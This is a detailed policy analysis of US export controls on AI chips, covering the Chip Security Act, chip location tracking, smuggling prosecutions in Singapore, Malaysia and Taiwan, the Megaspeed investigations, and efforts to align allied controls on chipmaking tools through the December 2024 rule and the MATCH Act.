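The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, but the full House did not vote on it. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote by the committee, but *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, gives a count of 42–0. The bill's status entry in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also records 42–0, so the committee very probably held a recorded vote.

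Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, and negotiators released a joint text on December 8, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the defense bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. As of December 8, the bill still needed final votes and the president's signature.

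*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June, gives the details, though the final wording may differ. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. It could choose among on-site audits, location checks through a landmark server, written assurances from a trusted company that controls the chips, and other methods it considers reliable. The choice could vary by country and company. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to.

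This flexibility makes the act's strength hard to predict. Depending on how strict it wanted to be, the Commerce Department could require signed location checks and build a registry from the results, or it could rely heavily on written assurances. It could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The June text is also weaker than the committee's, which required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location the owner could not confirm. Under the June text, the rule "may include" that duty.

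In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, makes two reasonable criticisms of the committee text. The text calls for "periodic" audits without saying that they should be random or unannounced, and it gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Stronger measures could take about four years, because Commerce has two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

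The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also estimates that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year, but that covers only requests for information from companies that don't need a license. The office does not count new license conditions as a mandate, so the figure is of little use for estimating what location checks would cost Nvidia or its customers.

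### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account. The association has a point that tracking is untested at large scale, but it is hard to argue that it is infeasible now that Nvidia is requiring its own location software abroad.

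Security is a more serious concern. Hackers could attack any new channel into a chip, and foreign customers may fear that Washington could use it to switch off their data centers. Foster originally wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported. But under the June text, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to the chip, or to meaningfully weaken the chip's cybersecurity. This should reassure customers somewhat, although it does not prohibit Commerce from using other powers to impose such features. The act would also not require hardware like the 5G design, which would be harder for an owner to evade.

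A federal record of every chip's location and user would raise privacy problems, particularly in countries that restrict the transfer of such data. The June text tells Commerce to take those laws into account. A location check only needs to show that a chip is outside China, so the chip designer could keep the detailed results and report only failed checks to BIS. This would reveal much less about ordinary customers than a federal record would, but BIS would depend more on the designer.

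Some industry groups fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers away. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which companies that support the bill rejected this. Supporters say reliable checks would make it safer to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Under the June text, Commerce would assess whether it could relax the controls for countries whose chips have such protections. For an honest Malaysian data center operator that now needs a license, a location check might be a fair trade for quicker approval.

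China is likely to object in any case. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls in Washington for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The policy is meant to deter buyers of smuggled chips, but the act also covers lawful exports, and tracking could make Chinese companies less willing to buy the H200s that Washington has decided to license. Commerce could limit that effect by using its power to vary the requirements by country, since a location check adds little when the chip is supposed to be in China.

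### Who has to know?

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and that customers monitor themselves carefully. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to anyone, without needing to know where its chips ended up.

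Nvidia checked at least some large customers. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports Huang's testimony that the company stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers, where staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". A month earlier, Huang had denied that there was any evidence of diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. Huang replied that the earlier statement "was not a lie" and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

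In March 2026 Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had influenced decisions to license chips for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This narrow assurance doesn't cover customers Nvidia failed to suspect or buyers further down the chain, though it matches the knowledge standard quite closely.

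Nvidia has promised to do more. Besides extending Fleet Intelligence, it has created compliance and national security posts, and Stanciuc reports that the new compliance chief will answer to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board matters because Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was an intelligence asset. Whatever investigators conclude, a compliance officer needs someone other than the chief executive to go to when a customer has personal ties to him.

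Nvidia is the company best placed to run location checks because it controls the firmware and can recognize its own chips. Server builders know more about delivery addresses, and only BIS can compare export filings across companies and impose penalties. Builders could register each chip's serial number and destination, Nvidia could run the location checks, and BIS could receive reports of failed checks and inspect a random sample of sites.

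Under the present rules, a company that looks harder for diverted chips may also collect evidence against itself. If sellers had to report missing chips by a fixed deadline, failing to report would itself be an offense, so they would gain much less by not looking.

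## What do the countries along the smuggling routes do?

Singapore does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). A dealer who ships Nvidia servers from Singapore to Shenzhen without a license therefore breaks American law but may not break Singapore's.

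Singapore and Malaysia restrict exports of sensitive goods, but their control lists largely follow international agreements, and the United States created its AI chip category, 3A090, unilaterally. A transit country could add the same chips to its own list. Its officials would then have to license the trade, and its government would be siding with the United States in a dispute with China, the largest trading partner of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

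Without such a law, prosecutors can look for another crime in the same deal, because a smuggler usually has to lie to someone. A buyer who tells a supplier it will use the servers itself but plans to pass them on may be committing fraud. Giving customs a false destination is an offense almost everywhere. An employee who helps outsiders get around the employer's checks may be guilty of breach of trust.

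These offenses cover the lie rather than the export itself, so a Singapore dealer who told everyone the truth about a Chinese customer might commit none of them. But American rules help foreign prosecutors indirectly. Sellers are expected under US law to ask who will use the chips, so a smuggler often has to put a false answer in writing.

### Singapore's fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over purchases of servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of the Aperia Group, Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales, and Li Ming controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports allegations that Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and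 told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out. Investigators found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone on to Malaysia.

Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia and that Wei has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors were still adding defendants to the case 21 months after the first charges. They charged Lim in April 2026 and four companies in July, when police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. On November 13, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia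 chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that Shi's next hearing is on January 4, 2027.

Police treat the 917 servers as proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. A company that bought them with reasonable grounds to believe they came from fraud can be guilty of money laundering, even if it never spoke to Dell or Super Micro. This lets Singapore pursue people further along the sales chain without using export law. An individual faces up to ten years in prison for each laundering count and up to 20 for each fraud count, so the possible sentences are about as heavy as in the American cases.

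A fraud charge has its own weakness because it requires that somebody tried to deceive the supplier. If the supplier's managers were in on the plan, as prosecutors in New York allege about Super Micro's sales to Company-1, the defense can argue that the false papers deceived nobody. No public evidence suggests this happened with Aperia's purchases, but the prosecution will probably still need the suppliers' records and witnesses.

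Singapore's government has tried to show that few restricted chips stay there. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the revenue billed to companies in Singapore involved no shipments into the country. The figure is not very reassuring about smuggling, because Singapore's investigators have since described servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market".

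### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has gone further and made some onward shipments an offense under its own law. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US-origin AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Traders must give 30 days' notice if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

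Malaysia requires traders to have a permit and give notice when they send AI chips out of the country, so prosecutors don't have to show that a smuggler deceived an American supplier. The rule does not stop a data center in Johor from renting chips to Chinese customers over a network, because those chips stay in Malaysia.

Enforcement has produced modest public results. In October 2026 Malaysia seized the $12.2 million shipment of falsely declared servers that Fortune reported. A month later, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government had received no evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. He wanted names and shipping manifests first, saying "We cannot simply accuse," according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

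His deputy then promised a review, under domestic law and with help from customs, of whether companies had re-exported chips (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The article also links to an earlier report that Malaysian police had been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025. The deputy announced the review 16 months after the permit rule, which suggests that nobody had been checking compliance systematically.

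On December 1 Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "[W]e don't even know who are importing these chips," he said, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This complaint is only partly fair, because the ministry should be able to start with the declarations importers file with Malaysian customs and the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. But the importer named on a declaration may be a freight forwarder, and the tariff category for servers does not show whether a machine contains a restricted chip. BIS and Nvidia have better information on both points.

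The list could make the permit rule much more useful. The rule now mainly affects traders who apply for a permit and smugglers whose boxes an officer happens to open. With the buyers' names, Malaysian officials could visit each large buyer and ask to see the chips.

### The Keelung indictment

Taiwan has more reason than the others to want the controls to work, because its factories make the chips and China's armed forces threaten the island. Its own Foreign Trade Act restricts exports of strategic goods, and an illegal export to a restricted destination can bring up to five years in prison. But the main charges in its case over Nvidia's B300 servers are for ordinary crimes.

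On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. Eight are charged with breach of trust and document forgery, and the ninth is accused of siphoning money from a distributor (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). The separate charge probably explains why *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives a lower count.

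ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that a group allegedly produced papers stating that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan. Prosecutors say 74 of them reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, which the group had declared as bound for Japan. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan, and some allegedly made fake websites.

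Customs therefore caught 43% of the servers, almost enough to wipe out a smuggler's profit at April's black-market prices. But this is a single case that investigators uncovered, and the average share caught across all shipments is surely far lower.

According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers. The prosecutors call an Nvidia manager, identified only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" who authorized the release of the B300s. If they are right, the check failed for much the same reason as at Super Micro, because someone with the authority to approve the sale was part of the scheme.

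Prosecutors want the maximum of five years for Chang and three others. The margin on 74 servers at April's prices would have been about $33 million before costs. Five years in prison would deter most salaried managers, but it may not deter an organizer who expects a large share of that sum.

The Super Micro manager charged in New York, Steven Chang, also lives in Taiwan. The United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty, so he may be most likely to face trial in a Taiwanese court. Taiwanese prosecutors would need a charge under their own law, and probably much of the American evidence.

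### Thailand and the Gulf

The buyer at the center of the Super Micro case was reportedly OBON, a company in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the $2.5 billion of servers it bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A Thai official with a list of large power connections could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing anything about chips.

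Thai law gives such an official weaker grounds to act than Malaysia's permit rule does. Thailand's main law on dual-use exports, passed in 2019, is about goods related to weapons of mass destruction, and it does not clearly cover a commercial server bound for a Chinese internet company. Thai prosecutors could still bring charges over false customs declarations if they could show that the exporter lied about the contents or destination.

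The United States has more control over who gets chips in the Gulf, because it has required licenses for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023 and can set conditions before the chips arrive. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both companies want more chips later, so they have a much stronger reason than a small reseller in Dubai to keep track of the first batch.

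| Place | Law available | Main case | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | fraud and money laundering | Aperia: five people and six companies charged | trading and finance hub; few chips stay |
| Malaysia | permit for US AI chips | inquiry into Megaspeed's local unit | nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 |
| Taiwan | breach of trust and forgery; strategic-goods law | Keelung: nine people charged | makes the chips and many of the servers |
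| Thailand | false declarations; 2019 law on weapons-related goods | OBON's purchases, the subject of US charges | small but growing data center industry |

### Two investigations of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the gap in its inventory, is the best test so far of how these governments work together. It bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. But Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and that visiting journalists found only two employees at the Singapore office. Megaspeed's imports from 2023 to November 2025 were worth at least $4.6 billion.

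The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore's police and customs opened their own in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The two governments seem to have investigated the company for months without sharing information. Singapore's ministry says it first learned of the American interest on June 24, 2025, the day BIS inspected Megaspeed.

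Commerce had already asked Nvidia in May for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say the June 24 inspection was carried out "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials", while Singapore calls it voluntary. On the same day, Singapore's police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, and impounded her passport, which BIS agents have no power to do in Singapore.

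The servers under investigation had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether someone had sent them elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. They could not find out from Singapore records alone, and Super Micro "provided limited cooperation", according to the ministry. Singapore therefore asked the US authorities for help on July 7, 2025, and several times from September, but says it has received little.

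Super Micro says that in Taiwan, by contrast, its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two former employees. American investigators may have had a good reason to hold back, because they were preparing the charges against Super Micro's co-founder that they unsealed in March 2026, and evidence sent abroad could have alerted suspects. But that would explain their silence only until March. The ministry made Singapore's complaint public on November 12, and the two US departments did not address it in their statement of November 16.

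In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She left on February 26, the day they returned her passport.

The Justice Department took over the American case after the June 2025 inspection. In mid-November 2026 it was still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". By then, a central witness had left the only country in the case known to have held her passport. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

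An Nvidia lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Singapore described her as one of Megaspeed's key controllers. If the US and Singapore had routinely exchanged evidence, they would have discovered the disagreement early.

### Where are Megaspeed's chips?

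Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. The company later said it had located "substantially" all of the rest by visiting more warehouses, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found in the extra warehouses. Grunewald also cites a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data center operators on Nvidia's list of visited sites said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

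Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It has called its business "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

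Nvidia and Megaspeed would both benefit from a count that finds every chip, so neither company's count is enough on its own. BIS and the Malaysian authorities could check the serial numbers together, without announcing which warehouse they would visit first. If the chips are there, the check would also clear Megaspeed of the most serious suspicion.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025, as Stanciuc reports. The chips may have come from stock that server builders and distributors already held, which Nvidia's list does not directly control. A government blacklist binds those companies too, but Washington did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its blacklist until November 2026.

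Later that month, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) described another Bloomberg investigation, which found restricted chips at a site in China linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg traced one server rack there to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The findings strengthen the case for investigating her other business dealings, but they do not show that the rack ever belonged to Megaspeed.

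Soon after the blacklisting became public, Malaysia told the operators of all 117 approved data center projects not to host the seven companies, lease them capacity or do business with them. That could hurt Megaspeed more than the blacklisting itself, because the company needs data centers to run its servers.

### Pressure from Washington, business with China

American pressure has clearly had some effect. In January 2025 US lawmakers singled out Singapore and called for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore charged the first three men the following month. Its government says the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that no other country asked for it. Even if a tip started the case, American attention may have affected how much effort police put into it.

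The timing of Malaysia's measures more strongly suggests a response to American pressure. The permit rule came ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was planning to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The domestic review and the instructions to data centers followed within weeks of the new American license requirement in November 2026. Threats seem to lead to new rules and announcements sooner than to prosecutions.

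Malaysia also needs the chips. Its data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, and many will be worth much less if Washington refuses export licenses. This is probably the strongest reason for Malaysian officials to cooperate. But the data centers also give them a reason to enforce the controls lightly, because an aggressive search for smuggled servers could drive away tenants, some of them Chinese.

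Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has tried to satisfy both the United States and China. On December 1 he said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips US companies make there go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Neither position has much to do with smuggling, since the Nvidia processors that pass through Malaysia are made in Taiwan. Anwar can therefore keep Malaysia open to Chinese factories and still help police the re-export of American chips.

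Sovereignty is also a practical constraint, because courts in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur need evidence of a local offense, not just an American accusation. American policy also keeps changing. Now that US exporters can seek licenses to sell H200s to China, a Malaysian minister might struggle to explain why a local trader should go to prison for selling the same chip.

Singapore has asked the United States for Super Micro's records, and Malaysia has asked for the names of chip buyers. If Washington shares the names, Malaysia may put them in a public registry, which would reveal Nvidia's customers to competitors and could show smugglers which companies the authorities are watching. Washington could start with a confidential list of the 20 or so largest buyers. That would cover many of the chips and let Washington see whether Malaysia uses the names to inspect anyone.

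## How are other countries that make chips and chipmaking tools brought into line?

A Chinese company would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia servers through Malaysia if it could openly buy equally good chips, or the machines to make them, from an American ally. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms each make something that China's AI industry needs. If their governments allowed those sales, the American controls would take orders away from American companies without depriving China of much.

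### What each country makes

ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and it dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with the best DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes, and SMIC has made AI processors for Huawei this way. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

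Japan's Tokyo Electron sells machines that deposit thin films on wafers and etch patterns into them, competing with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes finished processors. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of an American rule, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor.

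A made-up example shows why it matters which countries join the controls. Suppose a Chinese factory wants 100 etching machines a year. It normally buys 50 from an American firm that could supply up to 60, 35 from a Japanese firm that could supply up to 50, and 15 from a South Korean firm that could supply up to 30.

| Governments that ban sales | American sales | Japanese sales | South Korean sales | Machines the factory gets |
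|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |
| United States | 0 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| United States and Japan | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the United States acts alone, the American firm gives up 50 sales but the factory loses only 20 machines, because rivals supply another 30. Japan's ban then removes 50 machines at once. By then the South Korean firm has doubled its sales and can probably raise its prices, so its government has more to lose by joining than it did at the start. Any machines that China's own toolmakers can make add to the last column in every row.

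The example fits etching tools better than lithography tools. No other company can replace ASML's EUV machines, so the Dutch government could keep them out of China on its own. ASML has never shipped one there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

### Ten months behind

BIS restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, in the same rule that introduced the AI chip controls, before U.S. allies had agreed to do the same. Dutch and Japanese officials reached an informal understanding with the United States in January 2023 and then had to write their own regulations. Japan's license requirement for 23 types of equipment took effect on July 23, 2023, 289 days after the American rule. The Dutch requirement for the more advanced DUV machines took effect on September 1, 329 days after the American rule. Neither government named China in its regulation.

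In October 2023 BIS extended American jurisdiction to some slightly older ASML machines if the customer would use them to make advanced chips. The extension did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The Netherlands did not yet control these models, so ASML needed American permission to ship them to such customers. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own license requirement for the models, and ASML then applied to it instead of to BIS.

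BIS applied the same idea much more widely in December 2024. Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS therefore wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers certain advanced tools sent anywhere in China or another country in group D:5. The other covers a wider range of tools sent to particular organizations on the Entity List, mostly ones that make advanced chips or could help make them.

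Both versions can apply to a Dutch or Japanese machine whose only link to the United States is a chip inside it. If the factory that made the chip used American equipment, BIS can claim jurisdiction over the whole machine. Almost every modern chipmaking tool contains at least one chip, and American equipment is so common in chip factories that BIS tells sellers to treat even a single chip in a tool as a red flag.

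### Control it yourself, or we will

The December 2024 rule exempts most tools shipped from more than 30 named countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. An unlisted country can earn the same exemption for advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. A company headquartered in China cannot use the exemption, even if it ships from a listed country. In the same rule, BIS also dealt with South Korea's memory makers directly by putting high-bandwidth memory under US export controls.

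Under the exemption, a government can restrict the tools itself or let BIS do it. Its companies lose the Chinese orders either way, but if it writes its own rule, its officials judge each license application and can change the policy later. This gives a government that dislikes the controls a reason to adopt them, as the Dutch did with the older ASML machines.

The bargain was weaker for the named countries because they received the exemption in advance. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to international control regimes and "have the authority to control" the important tools, but a government can have that authority without using it. The Netherlands did use it, adding some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls on April 1, 2025, four months after the American rule. But ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands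 and Japan still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese factories, including models the companies can no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work.

BIS also left some room for American firms to compete. If a foreign company can freely sell a listed factory a tool that does the same job, BIS reviews an American firm's application to supply that factory case by case. In the example above, BIS can decide there is no point in giving up 50 sales to deny the factory 20 machines.

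### Did tool sales to China fall?

Total sales did not fall after the Dutch and Japanese measures. ASML's sales to China in 2024 were about three and a half times those of 2022. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports. The 2025 row combines ABC News' figure for total sales with the share that Stanciuc takes from POLITICO.

| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
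|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | about €10 billion | nearly a third |

Some of the growth looks like stockpiling. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch license requirement took effect. ASML said it was filling old orders, mostly for less advanced machines, while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Both explanations could be true, since Chinese buyers who expected a ban would have had reason to take early delivery of old orders.

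Similarly, about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China in early 2024, and their value was roughly 80% higher than a year before.

Total sales are a poor test of the controls, however, because the Dutch and Japanese rules covered only the more advanced equipment. Chinese companies were building many factories for ordinary chips, such as those in cars and appliances, and most of the tools for those factories needed no license. A better measure would be the number of restricted machines that reached China before and after each rule, but ASML does not publish its Chinese sales by model. The restrictions very probably prevented some sales of the best DUV machines, but Chinese factories had already bought many of them, and ASML's engineers could keep those machines running.

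### Why the existing international body has not served

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international body for controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia. They agree on common lists of sensitive goods, which each government applies under its own law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent for a global AI regime, alongside the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

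The Wassenaar Arrangement has worked poorly for controlling chipmaking tools. Members can add an item only by consensus, so Russia can block any addition, and since invading Ukraine in 2022 it has had strong reason to block controls that Washington wants. Taiwan is not a member. Even for listed items, one member can approve a sale that another has refused. The founding documents also bar members from directing the arrangement against any state, which makes it poorly suited to a policy aimed at China.

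Like-minded governments have instead copied one another's national lists. In September 2024, for example, BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, along with a license exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This approach gives Russia no say, but the lists can come to differ because each government translates the controls into its own law and updates them at its own pace.

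Other groups deal with enforcement. In 2023 Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States formed the Export Enforcement Five, whose agencies exchange information about suspected diversion. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a similar network in 2024 to protect sensitive technologies. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan also publish a joint list of about 50 tariff codes for goods that Russia's arms makers seek, so that customs officers and banks know which shipments to question. Such a list would be less precise for AI servers, because they share a tariff code with ordinary servers.

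Neither enforcement group includes Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan, which hold much of the evidence about chip smuggling. Singapore complained that it received little American help on Megaspeed, which suggests that a standing arrangement with those three governments would be more useful than another among countries that already cooperate closely.

The newest grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration with the United States, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch without signing, and Taiwan took part as a guest. The signatories promise to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. But the declaration is not legally binding,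 and it contains no common list of tools, no deadline for adopting controls and no penalty for ignoring them. It may support the controls mainly indirectly, because countries that get investment and secure supplies from the group have more to lose if they fall out with Washington over exports.

### The Cold War precedent

During the Cold War, the United States had a stronger instrument than Wassenaar, in which a single member can block a restriction. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from 1950 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members, most of them in NATO. Once CoCom had put an item on its strictest list, a member needed the unanimous approval of the others to sell it to the Soviet bloc.

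Even so, CoCom did not work smoothly. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno found in *Economic Containment* (1992) that the allies cooperated best on a fairly narrow list of goods with clear military value. They resisted American attempts to use the committee for broader economic warfare and secured large cuts to the list in 1954. CoCom also lost authority in the 1970s, when the United States itself became one of the main countries asking for exceptions. Under a 1951 law, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid, but presidents repeatedly granted exemptions rather than cut off an ally.

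Companies also evaded export controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment suited to making quieter submarine propellers. They lied about what the machines could do to get export licenses. American officials learned of the sale only years later.

The Soviet Union stayed well behind the West in computing. The embargo probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because central planning would have held back Soviet computer makers anyway. China is a harder target because its companies are far more commercially capable than Soviet ones were and buy a large share of the world's chipmaking tools. The Soviet bloc was a minor customer for Western electronics firms, so an ally gives up much more by restricting sales today.

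### The MATCH Act

The December 2024 exemption relies on trust, which Congress is close to replacing with a deadline. As introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, sets out the following steps.

- Within 60 days of enactment, federal agencies list the tools and the Chinese factories that the act covers. They begin talks with allies at once.
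- Within 150 days, they either certify that every allied country making such tools has adopted matching controls or name the ones that have not.
- If any have not, the agencies extend American jurisdiction to those countries' tools and block sales to the listed factories. The test for American content drops to anything above zero.
- The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

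If a country later adopts matching controls, the agencies may lift the American controls on its exports. If the country then weakens its controls, the agencies must reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding that it has done so.

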